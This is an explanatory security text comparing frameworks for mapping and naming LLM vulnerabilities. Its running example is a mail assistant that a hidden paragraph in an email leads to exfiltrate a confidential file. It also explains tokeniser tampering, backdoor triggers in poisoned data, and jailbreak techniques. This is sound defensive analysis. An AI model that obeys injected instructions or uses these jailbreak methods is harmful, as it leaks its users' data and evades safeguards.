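Before the model can process text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a number. NVIDIA's red team, a group that attacks systems to improve them, described how an attacker could alter the tokeniser's table of tokens and numbers so that the model processes "deny" as "allow". Another version of the attack corrupts the answer after the model has computed it correctly. Neither attack changes the weights, so a check on the weights would not detect either one.

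The text then passes through the model itself. SentinelOne, a security company, divides this journey into five stages: tokenisation, embedding, positional encoding, attention and decoding. Embedding turns each token's number into a vector, a long list of numbers, and positional encoding adds the token's place in the sequence. In the attention stage, the model calculates how much each token should draw on the tokens before it. In the standard formula, the share that token *i* gives to token *j* is

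```
share(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)
```

The model computes the vectors q and k from the tokens' current representations, using its trained weights. Each vector has d entries, and the sum runs over every token *m* up to and including *i*.

The formula has no term for who wrote a token, so an LLM has no strict barrier between instructions and data. Even if training raises the system prompt's influence, a stranger's sentence enters the same sum and can still receive a large share.

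The usual goals of training add to the problem. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account of Microsoft's work, explains that indirect prompt injection works because LLMs learn to follow users' instructions and struggle to distinguish among several inputs. A model that followed no instructions would resist this attack, but it would not be useful.

Many systems retrieve documents by converting an employee's question and each stored document into vectors, then copying the documents with the closest vectors into the context window. Closeness measures similarity of meaning, not trustworthiness, so an attacker who can add one file to the store can make it likely to be retrieved by writing it to resemble a question that employees often ask. The context window also has a limited size, and some applications drop the oldest text when it fills up. In those applications,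 a very long email can push out the safety instructions if the builder has not protected the system prompt.

### Why training data ranks first

Alhajjar and colleagues compare the components and conclude that training data presents the greatest overall risk. Poisoned or unverified data can embed a weakness in the model during development, which then spreads to each deployment and persists. They describe the context window, retrieval and the boundaries between prompts as major points of exposure, because an outsider can reach them with a carefully written input. They find the most threatening vulnerabilities in training data, context windows and retrieval systems, and recommend prioritizing controls on these.

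Incident data is currently too incomplete to settle this ranking. The CVE records that Maugeri searched contained few attacks on AI, and a successful poisoning may go unnoticed until someone uses the trigger. The ranking must therefore rest largely on expert judgement about how far a flaw would spread, how long it would last and how easily an attacker could introduce it. RAND's peer reviewers can check that reasoning, but they cannot supply the missing data. Another panel could reasonably put the context window first, because anyone who can send an email can try to attack it.

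The ranking also applies to AI systems in general, and one company's priorities may differ. The company with the mail assistant did not train its model and probably cannot inspect the provider's training data. It can ask the provider where the data came from, but it has far more control over which emails and documents reach the context window. The order is different for the model's developer, because one poisoned dataset could affect every customer.

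Assessors who centre their map on the model can also overlook ordinary bugs. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) examined CVE records for software used to build and run LLM applications. Only 98 of the vulnerabilities (18.5%) were specific to LLMs. Of these, 24 arose because software failed to check a model's output before using it, for instance in a database command. The other 81.5% came from familiar weaknesses such as poor access control and path traversal, in which an attacker gets a program to open files outside its intended folder.

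These figures are consistent with RAND's, because RAND counts types of weakness and the study of CVE records counts published instances. Thirty-one types could produce few or many records. Flaws in models are also less likely to receive a CVE identifier. But an assessor who examined only the model would miss most of the vulnerabilities reported in this software.

### Weaknesses that a patch cannot remove

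Alhajjar and colleagues describe many AI vulnerabilities as only partially patchable. An update may block some attacks or make them less likely to work, but the underlying weakness remains and can reappear in later versions of the model.

Some of these flaws are easier to fix than others. The owner of an altered tokeniser can remove the flaw by restoring the original file and verifying it each time the program starts. Memorisation is harder to fix. A developer can delete repeated passages from the training data and retrain, but the new model may memorise other passages. An output filter can catch some of what the model still recites. Further training cannot fully separate instructions from data, because attention still mixes text from every source.

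RAND's researchers acknowledge that ordinary computing has such weaknesses too. The original email protocol lets a sender write any name in the "From" line. Later standards help receiving servers detect forgeries, but some still get through, so companies train staff to confirm payment requests by telephone. For AI, RAND similarly recommends that organisations verify where data comes from, limit what the system can do and monitor its behaviour, though these measures may only reduce the risk.

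Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, proved mathematically that no set of guardrails can robustly enforce a policy on an AI system. These guardrails include programs that run alongside a model to check its output or restrict its tools. The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem to hostile prompts. That theorem implies that any checker of proofs will fail to establish some true statement. NIST (2026), where Vassilev works, presented the proof as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems.

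The proof shows that a successful attack exists, but not how long an attacker would need to find it or how much harm it would do. Stronger defenses are still worthwhile, even if they can't prevent every attack. Because some attack will remain possible, a patch is not enough to close a finding about prompt injection. The assessor's report should also state what the assistant could still do if an attack succeeded.

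### STRIDE and the seven layers of MAESTRO

Many security teams already divide systems with STRIDE, a method from Microsoft that sorts threats into six types. A team usually draws the system as a diagram of programs, data stores, outside parties and the data that moves between them, then goes through the six types for each part. Applied to the mail assistant, they look like this:

| Threat type | Meaning | Example in the mail assistant |
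|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A stranger's email claims to come from the finance director |
| Tampering | Altering data | An email plants a false note in the assistant's memory |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove it | The log does not show whether an employee or the software sent a file |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data to the wrong person | The merger file leaves the company |
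| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | An email sets off an endless series of searches |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining access beyond one's rights | A stranger gains the use of an employee's access |

STRIDE would therefore identify the consequences of the attack on the mail assistant, and a careful team would also mark the point where a stranger's text enters a trusted program. But STRIDE does not indicate that the model might treat a sentence in an email as a command. Bishop Fox's *Taking MAESTRO in STRIDE* traces the difficulty to the diagram, because an agent is a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. An agent may also be a trusted insider to one process and a potentially malicious outsider to another.

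In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, Huang (2025) reviewed STRIDE and five other methods for the Cloud Security Alliance and found each useful but incomplete for agents. Huang argues that STRIDE, for example, lacks guidance on data poisoning and on interactions between agents. This slightly overstates the gap, because STRIDE's tampering category includes poisoning, but a team that has never heard of poisoning may not think to look for it there.

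Huang's alternative is MAESTRO, short for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome. It divides an agent and its surroundings into seven layers and lists threats for each. The last column of the table below applies the layers to the mail assistant.

| Layer | Contents | Example of a threat | In the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Applications and marketplaces where people use agents | An attacker manipulates an agent's goals or its use of tools | The assistant that staff use |
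| 6. Security and compliance | Safeguards across all the other layers, including AI agents that do security work | Poisoned data causes a security agent to miss an attack | A filter for incoming mail |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and alerts | A log exposes confidential data | The record of searches and sent messages |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The computers that run the agent | An attacker moves from one server to another | The company's cloud servers |
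| 3. Agent frameworks | Toolkits for building agents | A software library contains malicious code | The program that fills the context window and runs tools |
| 2. Data operations | Databases and retrieval systems | An attacker steals or poisons data | Internal documents and memory |
| 1. Foundation models | The model itself | Crafted input fools the model | The provider's LLM |

Much of this list repeats STRIDE's categories in more detail. Denial of service appears in layers 2, 3, 4 and 5, repudiation has its own entry in layer 7, and agent impersonation is a kind of spoofing. MAESTRO also builds on PASTA, a method for analyzing how an attacker would proceed and what the business would lose, and LINDDUN, which focuses on privacy.

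Most of the additions for agents are in the top layer. They include manipulating an agent's goals, misusing its tools and placing false entries in the registries agents use to find one another. Huang also asks teams to consider what happens when several agents interact, and to rank threats by likelihood and impact. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets agents make payments, similarly contrasts STRIDE, which is used to examine components and data flows, with MAESTRO, which is used for agents and their interactions.

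The seven layers do not always suit a small system. Huang's threats for the security layer nearly all concern AI agents that do security work, so a company without such agents would find little there about who may read or send a file. The Cloud Security Alliance's revised version, *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open peer review in June, has ten layers in three domains, including layers for governance, safety, monitoring and identity management that apply across the others.

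Instead of adding layers, *ASTRIDE* (2025) keeps the six STRIDE threat types and adds a seventh for attacks specific to AI agents, such as unsafe use of tools. It also uses AI models to identify threats from a diagram of the system. A team that knows STRIDE could adopt this quickly, but the new category covers attacks as different as poisoned memory and hijacked goals, and it does not indicate where in the system to look for them.

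### Cisco's map of the lifecycle

A flaw may enter a system months before anyone exploits it. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) therefore covers five phases: collecting and selecting data, training and validating the model, deploying it and connecting it to other software, running it, and responding to incidents. A defence that works in one phase may be useless in another. Screening the training data, for example, does not protect the running system from a malicious email.

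The framework also covers both security and safety, which most catalogues treat separately. Chang and colleagues define AI security as protecting systems from unauthorised use, loss of availability and damage to their integrity, and keeping people accountable for what the systems do. They define AI safety as helping to ensure that systems behave ethically, reliably and in line with human values. An attack can involve both, such as when someone uses a jailbreak to obtain hate speech or malicious code.

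The taxonomy has four levels. The top level consists of 19 objectives, which describe what an attacker wants. The next two levels contain 40 techniques and 112 more specific subtechniques. The lowest level is procedures, the exact steps and tools of an attack, which Cisco does not catalogue because they change too quickly. One subtechnique under the objective of impersonation, for example, is spoofing a trusted agent or service. An attacker could register a malicious tool under the same name as a legitimate database tool but with higher priority, so that agents send their queries to the attacker.

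Two further lists cover particular parts of a system. One has 14 threats to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The other has 22 threats to the supply chain, including malicious model files and tampered software packages.

For safety, the framework lists 25 kinds of harmful content, including scams, self-harm, misinformation and unauthorised medical advice. These make up more than a fifth of its 112 subtechniques, and they describe what a model produces rather than how someone attacks it. A model can give false medical advice without any attacker. Listing harmful content alongside attacks is still useful for planning tests. Chang and colleagues suggest checking whether various jailbreak methods can produce each kind of content, which gives 125 combinations for the taxonomy's five jailbreak subtechniques.

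Although the framework pays attention to the lifecycle, it sorts attacks by objective and leaves users to work out the phase themselves, which can be confusing. For example, the taxonomy lists knowledge base poisoning under training data poisoning, although an attacker can corrupt a company's document store long after training has ended. Some labels also differ within the report. Technique AITech-1.3 is "Multi-Agent Prompt Injection" in the main text and "Goal Manipulation" in the appendix, so two teams could use the same number for different findings.

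Chang and colleagues compare Cisco's framework with MITRE ATLAS, OWASP's lists, industry guidelines and NIST's attack taxonomy, of which NIST (2026) released a new draft in November. Only Cisco's framework receives a "yes" on all seven criteria. Cisco chose the criteria and did the marking, so the result is best read as describing what the framework tries to cover. Chang and colleagues do not test whether teams that use the framework find more vulnerabilities, and they acknowledge that its first release does not comprehensively match attacks to safeguards.

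### The mail attack on all three maps

The table uses the stranger's email with the hidden paragraph to compare the three frameworks. It gives a plausible place for each step of the attack, though other assessors might choose differently.

| Step | RAND's components | MAESTRO's layers | Cisco's taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hidden paragraph enters the context window | Context window and prompt boundaries | Agent frameworks | Indirect prompt injection (AITech-1.2) |
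| The model follows the paragraph | Transformer layers | Foundation models, with goal manipulation in the agent ecosystem | Goal hijacking (OB-001) |
| The software retrieves the merger file | Retrieval | Data operations | Abuse of delegated authority (AITech-14.2) |
| The software sends the file | Deployment interface | Tool misuse in the agent ecosystem | Data exfiltration via agent tooling (AISubtech-8.2.3) |
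| A note remains in memory | Context window, in later sessions | Data operations | Memory injection (AISubtech-5.1.1) |

RAND's map best explains why the attack works. It points the assessor to the context window and the model's inability to separate instructions from data, and it indicates that a patch will not be enough. It is less helpful for assessing the company's decision to let the software send attachments without approval, because that is a choice about how staff work, not a flaw in a component.

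MAESTRO's entry on tool misuse draws attention to that choice, and its monitoring layer prompts the assessor to check whether anyone would notice the theft. But MAESTRO splits this one attack across at least four layers. If a different team is responsible for each layer, every team may record a minor problem without any of them reporting that a stranger can obtain the merger file.

Cisco's taxonomy has the most exact names, and a tester can record its identifiers for another company to look up. The lifecycle adds dates and responsibilities. Someone granted the sending permission when the company connected the assistant to its mail, the attack came while the assistant was running, and the response must include deleting the note from memory. Cisco's names do not show how the steps depend on one another, so a report that lists indirect prompt injection and data exfiltration could be describing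 two unrelated findings.

### Failures between parts that work as designed

Every program in the mail assistant may pass its own tests, and the model does roughly what its training rewarded, which is to follow instructions. The harm comes from combining them. Security specialists call this pattern the confused deputy, in which someone who lacks the authority to do something tricks a program that legitimately has it into doing it for them.

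An inspection of one part at a time will therefore miss the problem. Checking the parts in pairs is a start, but MAESTRO's original seven layers already form 21 pairs and the new version's ten form 45, and the mail attack involves more than two. It is more practical to follow the data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) offers a basis for this by treating LLM vulnerabilities as failures of information flow, provenance, privilege and state. Each of the four leads to a question about the mail assistant:

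- Information flow: can text from a stranger influence a message that leaves the company?
- Provenance: does the software keep track of who wrote each passage in the context window?
- Privilege: whose access does the assistant use when it searches for a file?
- State: what does the assistant save, and which later sessions will read it?

The answers show the full path of an attack. Text from a stranger can trigger an outgoing message, and nothing marks that text as coming from a stranger. The search runs with the employee's access, and a note can carry the attack into the next session. The company can block the attack at any of several points along this path.

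The same survey points out that the consequences of a poisoning attempt depend on whether the malicious text is in the original training data, a retrieval store, a tool's description or a persistent memory. For the mail assistant, the company can delete a poisoned document in minutes, but only the provider can retrain the model. An assessor should therefore record where the text entered as well as what it did.

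Following data through the system also reveals attacks that exploit no weakness in the model. Microsoft's red team described one that only a safer method of transmitting data could prevent. Another of its cases was server-side request forgery, a long-known flaw that lets an attacker make a server send requests to places the attacker cannot reach directly.

A map drawn this way goes out of date whenever the system changes. If the company connects the mail assistant to a calendar, for example, anyone who can send an invitation has a new way to get text to the model. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) observes that companies already run agents that browse the web, query databases and send emails, while their threat models lag behind.

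## Catalogues of attacks, weaknesses and risks

Once the assessors know how a stranger's email can make the mail assistant send out a confidential file, they have to name the problem. The obvious name is "prompt injection", but the term has a slightly different meaning in each of the three kinds of catalogue that include it.

A catalogue of attacks describes what an attacker does. A catalogue of weaknesses describes the types of flaw that make attacks possible. A list of risks describes the dangers an organisation should plan for, usually in order of importance. On the accounting website, the attack is Ana using a crafted search term to reach the database, the weakness is CWE-89, and the risk is that strangers will read customers' invoices. People who confuse the three may name an attack in a report when the developers need to know the flaw, or count one incident three times.

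### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

NIST AI 100-2, a taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues published in March 2025, covers attacks on predictive AI, which classifies things or makes forecasts, and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. It sorts the attacks on each type along four dimensions.

| Dimension | Main values | The stranger's email |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of learning | Training, or deployment, when people use the finished model | Deployment |
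| Attacker's goal | To disrupt the system, make its output wrong, extract private information or misuse it | To extract private information |
| Attacker's access | To the training data, the model, its query interface or material that it reads | One email that the model reads |
| Attacker's knowledge | Full, partial or none | Little or none |

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's design and can examine its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. A grey-box attack falls between the two. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, point out that a black-box attacker may be a legitimate user of a public interface.

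Evasion takes place at deployment. The attacker changes an input slightly so that the model gives the wrong answer, for instance by altering an image so that a classifier takes a stop sign for a speed limit. One white-box technique, the fast gradient sign method, calculates the altered image x′ from the original x:

```
x′ = x + ε · sign(∇x L(x, y))
```

L is the model's error when the correct answer is y. The gradient ∇x L shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would increase the error. The method changes every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the error. Each change may be invisible, but if an image has 10,000 pixels and each change moves the model's score by 0.001, together they move it by 10.

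A black-box attacker cannot calculate this gradient, but can adjust the input repeatedly and watch how the output changes. The attacker can also work out an alteration that fools a similar model and try it on the target.

Poisoning takes place during training. Suppose a spam filter learns from 100 emails that contain the word "invoice", of which 90 are spam. The filter will treat the word as a strong sign of spam. If an attacker adds 300 harmless emails containing the word to the training data, only 90 of the 400, or 22.5%, are spam, and the filter may start to let fake invoices through. An attacker needs far fewer examples for a phrase that appears nowhere else in the data, because there are no legitimate examples to outweigh. Attackers therefore use such phrases as triggers for backdoors, which ordinary tests miss.

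Privacy attacks extract information about the training data, through membership inference or the recitation of memorised text, or copy the model itself, which is called model extraction. For example, a simple loan-scoring model might multiply each of ten facts about an applicant by a weight and add a constant. An attacker can calculate these eleven unknown numbers from eleven well-chosen queries if the model returns exact scores. An LLM has billions of weights and usually returns text, so an attacker instead trains a substitute on its answers. The attacker has white-box access to the substitute and can use it to prepare an evasion attack on the original.

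Misuse, the goal that applies only to generative AI, usually involves a jailbreak. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by showing it examples of them. If an attacker writes the request in code, in a rare language or as a scene from a play, it may be too unlike those examples for the model to refuse. Attackers can also exploit the way LLMs extend text one piece at a time. If the attacker gets the model to begin its answer by agreeing, the model is unlikely to continue with a refusal.

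An indirect prompt injection can serve any of the four goals. An attacker could use the hidden paragraph in the stranger's email to obtain the merger file, to make the assistant misstate a figure in its summary, or to keep it searching forever. A finding labelled "indirect prompt injection" is therefore incomplete until the assessor adds what the attacker could achieve.

### MITRE ATLAS and its case studies

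MITRE ATLAS arranges attacks by the steps an intruder might take. It began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE and Microsoft developed with other organisations, and took its present name in 2021. Like ATT&CK, it groups techniques, some with subtechniques, under tactics such as gaining a first foothold or taking data out. It also lists mitigations and case studies. In October 2025 it had 15 tactics and 66 techniques, but MITRE revises it often, so assessors should record the version used for each finding.

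Many of ATLAS's tactics come from ATT&CK, with techniques adapted to AI. Foundjem and colleagues give examples from the preparatory stage, in which an attacker might read the victim's technical blog and research papers (reconnaissance) or obtain a ready-made toolkit for attacking models (resource development). ATLAS also has its own tactics, including one for gaining access to a model and another for preparing the attack, for instance by training a substitute model.

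The case studies show how attackers or researchers combined these techniques. One covers Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and designed to learn from its conversations. Users coordinated to send it abusive messages, it began to produce similar ones, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. ATLAS treats this as poisoning, which attackers can sometimes carry out without access to a developer's files.

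ATLAS describes the attack on the mail assistant as a sequence of techniques. The attacker uses the indirect form of LLM Prompt Injection to get instructions to the model, then Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation to send the file out. If a note remains in the assistant's memory, the attack persists through AI Agent Context Poisoning. With this sequence, the company's security staff can look for several events in their logs, so if they miss the email, they might still notice the outgoing message.

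ATLAS can't show how common each technique is, because a case study needs only one documented example. Foundjem and colleagues looked for gaps in ATLAS by assembling 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS itself, 12 from the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reported harms) and 55 from research papers. They report several that ATLAS did not cover, including theft of commercial LLMs through their query interfaces and leaks of memorised data.

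That result needs some caution. More than half of the threats came from research papers, so attackers may never have used them outside a laboratory. ATLAS already has a general technique for extracting a model through its interface, so some of the gaps are probably specific methods within techniques it already covers. Foundjem and colleagues used ChatGPT-4o to extract techniques from more than 300 articles. Their results describe GPT-2, a transformer, as a convolutional neural network, a design used mainly for images. A person should check such labels before anyone relies on them.

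MITRE has also begun to add AI attacks to ATT&CK itself. Version 20, released on 13 October 2026, includes prompt injection and data theft through AI agents (三村, 2026, *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*). A security team that already uses ATT&CK can now record the mail attack without learning a second catalogue, but the attack may have a separate number in each catalogue.

### Weaknesses in the CWE catalogue

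The mail assistant's developers can use an attack label to identify what happened to their product, but they also need to know which flaw to fix. MITRE added a view for this purpose to the CWE catalogue in version 4.20, released on 30 April 2026. A view is a selection of entries for a particular audience. This one, *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* (number 1448), has 17 of the catalogue's 944 weaknesses in two categories. Category 1446 contains four that are specific to AI, and category 1447 contains ordinary software weaknesses that often appear in AI products.

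| AI-specific entry | Short description |
|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | A recognition system mishandles input that someone has altered to fool it |
| CWE-1426 | A product does not properly check what a generative model produces |
| CWE-1427 | A product builds prompts from outside text that the LLM cannot tell apart from the developer's instructions |
| CWE-1434 | A product runs a generative model with settings that cause too many errors |

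CWE-1039 is the weakness behind evasion attacks on systems that recognise images, sounds and similar data. It applies if a product neither detects altered inputs nor handles them properly. A driving system could therefore reduce the weakness without a perfect model, for instance by checking the road signs its camera recognises against a map.

CWE-1426 is a product's failure to check a model's output against its security, content or privacy policy. The check is needed because the product can't directly control the model. In the mail assistant, the model's output includes a request to send a file to a stranger. Software that carries out this request without checking the recipient has this weakness, whatever caused the request.

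CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", covers prompt injection. Its name follows the pattern of CWE-89, the entry for SQL injection, but an injected English sentence has no special characters for a developer to neutralise. Marking more clearly where untrusted text, such as an email, begins and ends can reduce the weakness but does not eliminate it.

CWE-1434 covers settings such as temperature, which controls how random an LLM's choice of words is. The model gives each possible token *i* a score z_i, and software converts the scores into probabilities using the temperature T:

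```
p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)
```

Suppose that only two commands are possible, and the model gives the right one a score of 4 and the wrong one a score of 0. The software picks the wrong command about 1.8% of the time at a temperature of 1, and about 12% of the time at a temperature of 2. The higher error rate may be dangerous in a program that deletes files, even if it is acceptable in one that writes poems.

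### Old weaknesses in new products

The other 13 entries in the view describe flaws that security teams already know from ordinary software.

| CWE entries | Type of flaw | Example in an AI product |
|---|---|---|
| 94, 95, 1336 | A program runs outside text as code, or as part of a template | A calculator tool runs whatever code the model writes |
| 77, 78 | Outside text becomes part of a system command | A programming agent pastes a file's name into a command |
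| 79, 116 | A program passes on text without encoding it safely | A web page displays a model's answer and runs a script inside it |
| 22, 434 | A program opens or accepts files that it should not | An agent saves a download outside its own folder |
| 502 | A program rebuilds stored objects without checking them | A framework loads a malicious pickle file |
| 250, 862 | A program has unnecessary privileges, or does not check whether an action is allowed | An assistant that only summarises mail can also send it |
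| 918 | A server fetches an address without checking where it leads | An agent opens an internal page for an outsider |

CVE-2023-29374 records a code injection vulnerability in LangChain, a toolkit for building LLM applications. One of its components answered arithmetic questions by asking a model to write Python code and then running the code. A crafted question could therefore run other commands on the machine. The attack involved prompt injection, but a developer could stop the damage without improving the model if they replaced the Python interpreter with a program that does only arithmetic.

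According to MITRE's notes on the view, many public reports of AI vulnerabilities ultimately result from common weaknesses like these. The available counts support this. The supply-chain study described earlier found that more than four-fifths of the published vulnerabilities in software for LLM applications were not specific to LLMs. Foundjem and colleagues examined 854 repositories of machine learning code and found that the most frequent problems were denial of service, poor input validation and buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. These counts overrepresent flaws in code, because flaws in models seldom receive public records, but code is also the part that most companies using AI can repair.

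The view has gaps. RAND's researchers identified 31 classes of AI vulnerability, but CWE has only four AI-specific entries, and none covers poisoned training data or memorised text. MITRE also places three of the four in category 1447, although prompt construction is hardly a general software weakness. MITRE expects to revise the view often.

MITRE's page for category 1446, *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, acknowledges that common attacks on AI are still hard to distinguish from the weaknesses that allow them. "Data poisoning", for example, describes what an attacker does. The corresponding weakness might be that a developer collects web pages without recording where they came from, or trains on them without looking for suspicious patterns, and those two flaws have different remedies. MITRE also defines weaknesses by insecure behaviour, whether the cause is code, configuration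 or data, so a flaw that a model learned in training can be a weakness, as a faulty line of code can.

MITRE prohibits assessors from labelling a vulnerability as CWE-1446 or CWE-1448 because categories and views only group weaknesses. A developer reading a record with CWE-1446 as its weakness type would learn that the problem involves AI but nothing about how to fix it.

### OWASP's ten risks for LLM applications

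A company that cannot fix every weakness it finds also needs to know which dangers matter most. Many use the lists of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes free security guidance. On 3 August 2026 it released the *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, which OWASP (2026) describes as the work of hundreds of AI security experts.

| Rank | Risk | What it covers | Rank in 2025 |
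|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | Input changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Confidential data leaves through an unauthorised channel | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive Agency | A model has too many functions or permissions, or too much freedom to act | 6 |
| 4 | Supply Chain | A model, dataset or program from elsewhere is unsafe or is not what it claims to be | 3 |
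| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | An attacker corrupts the data or the tuning of a model | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs, slows the service or lets someone copy the model | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | False or unsupported output misleads a person or another program | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | An outsider obtains the system prompt, tool descriptions or other hidden text | 7, as System Prompt Leakage |
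| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws in similarity search expose data or corrupt what the model retrieves | 8 |
| 10 | Improper Output Handling | Software uses a model's output without checking it properly | 5 |

OWASP has a separate list for agents, which applies when a model takes actions and keeps memories between sessions. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for AI agents, many incidents are borderline cases, and OWASP advises teams to read both lists.

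Some entries are easy to confuse. A model recommending a medicine that does not exist is a case of Misinformation, while a website running a harmful script that a model wrote is a case of Improper Output Handling. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses can cause harm even when the retrieved text contains no instructions. An SC Media article produced with OWASP gives the example of a service with many customers, where an attacker might infer what is in another customer's documents even though the login controls work.

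The numbering changes between editions. LLM06 meant Excessive Agency in 2025 and means Unbounded Consumption in 2026. Respan therefore recommends that a report state the edition, as in "LLM06:2026".

The rise of Excessive Agency reflects the spread of agents, though not everyone agrees with the ranking. Larry Maccherone, a founder quoted by the software security company ReversingLabs, argues that an AI system needs enough agency to find and repair its own flaws. That may be a reason to let an agent edit its own code in a closed test environment, but it is a much weaker reason to let a mail assistant send files to strangers, which doesn't help with repairs. MITRE lists "Excessive Agency" as another name for CWE-250, the old weakness of running a program with unnecessary privileges, so the usual remedy of removing those privileges applies too.

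### How OWASP ranked the risks

Earlier editions of the OWASP ranking relied on practitioners' votes. For 2026, the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Steve Wilson, the project's co-chair, told ReversingLabs that 6,639 of them were described in enough detail for classifiers to sort. OWASP gave the vote three-quarters of the weight in the ranking and the incidents one-quarter, so that one unusual year could not override the practitioners' judgement.

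These weights do not fully explain the result. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but on incident counts alone it would have missed the top ten. If OWASP had averaged the ranks, prompt injection would have scored at best

```
0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5
```

If Sensitive Information Disclosure came second on both measures, it would have scored 2, and that lower score would have put it first. OWASP must have combined something other than ranks, such as vote totals in which prompt injection had a large lead, or adjusted the result by judgement. The list is not a reliable measure of how often each problem occurs.

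Misinformation shows the opposite pattern. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident record, the widest gap on the list. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) suggests that many teams still think of a wrong answer as something a person reads in a chat window. In an agent, a wrong answer may trigger an action. Invicti, which sells security testing, gives the example of a programming assistant that reports a nonexistent critical vulnerability, which an engineer then spends three hours looking for.

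### Why few incidents count as prompt injection

OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP as saying that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti goes further and takes the low count as a sign that the defences are working.

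Safeguards outside the model are a plausible explanation for this, because they can reduce the number of incidents even if models remain easy to fool. Suppose the hidden paragraph fools the mail assistant's model, but the software asks an employee to approve the outgoing message and the employee refuses. The message never leaves the company, and nobody files a public report.

Models still seem easy to fool. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models learn to detect them. Ariel Fogel, a researcher with OWASP, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). If defences explain the low count, most of their effect must come from the software around the models.

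The explanation does not fit Sensitive Information Disclosure well. Companies also work hard to prevent leaks, so successful defences should keep leaks out of the incident record too, yet OWASP found that the vote and the record agree closely on that risk. Leaks may be harder to conceal, since victims notice them and many laws require companies to report them. But if so, reporting habits shape the record, and they could account for much of the low count without any defence effect.

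Several obstacles make prompt injections harder to report and record. More than a third of the AI vendors that Piao and colleagues examined had no channel for reporting flaws. Flaws in a tool that a company builds only for its own staff should not receive CVE identifiers, so an injection in such a tool may never reach a vulnerability database. The classifiers also left out 1,075 incidents, about 14% of the total, for lack of detail. A short report might record that an assistant revealed a file but omit the hidden instruction that caused it.

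The categories may matter even more, because OWASP's list mixes attacks, such as prompt injection, with flaws, such as excessive agency, and harms, such as information disclosure. The mail attack involves all three. If the classifiers assigned each incident to a single category, they could easily have counted an attack like this one as a disclosure, because the stolen file is the most visible part. The GitLab record for prompt injection presents the same choice, since it describes the theft of a private issue. A classifier that consistently chose the harm would make prompt injection look rare, however often it happened.

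The choice of databases could also produce both anomalies. A database of AI harms collects events that people notice, such as a chatbot giving false advice, and these do not require an attacker. Vulnerability databases mostly contain flaws in code. Combining the two would yield many cases of misinformation and supply-chain problems, but few of an attack that may leave visible traces only in a company's private logs.

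Practitioners may also overestimate prompt injection. Researchers demonstrate it often, and some of the people who rank it work for companies that sell protection. Wilson, for instance, is an executive at the security company Exabeam (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*). But even an accurate count would not settle the ranking, because a wrong answer and a stolen database would each count once, and a rare attack can deserve first place if it does enough damage.

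If defences keep the count low, companies' logs should contain many blocked injections, and more injections should succeed against companies with weaker defences. If the count is low because of how incidents are categorised, the disclosures and unwanted actions among the 6,639 incidents should include many injections. Researchers could check this with fairly little effort by recording both the method and the harm for each incident in a sample.

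The case for the defence effect is weak without such a check. OWASP interprets the low count as support for ranking prompt injection first, but a high count would have supported that ranking too, so the data could hardly have changed the conclusion. Incomplete reporting and overlapping categories, both known features of the record, are enough to explain the low count. It does not justify an assessor skipping tests for prompt injection, nor is it evidence that a particular product's defences work.

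### The mail attack under each catalogue

The assessors can now label the stranger's email in all of them.

| Catalogue | Label for the mail attack |
|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | Indirect prompt injection at deployment, with the goal of extracting private information |
| MITRE ATLAS | LLM Prompt Injection (indirect), then Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| CWE | CWE-1427 for the prompt, CWE-1426 for the unchecked request to send, and possibly CWE-250 or CWE-862 for the permission |
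| OWASP | LLM01:2026 as the cause, LLM03:2026 as the condition that made it dangerous and LLM02:2026 as the result |

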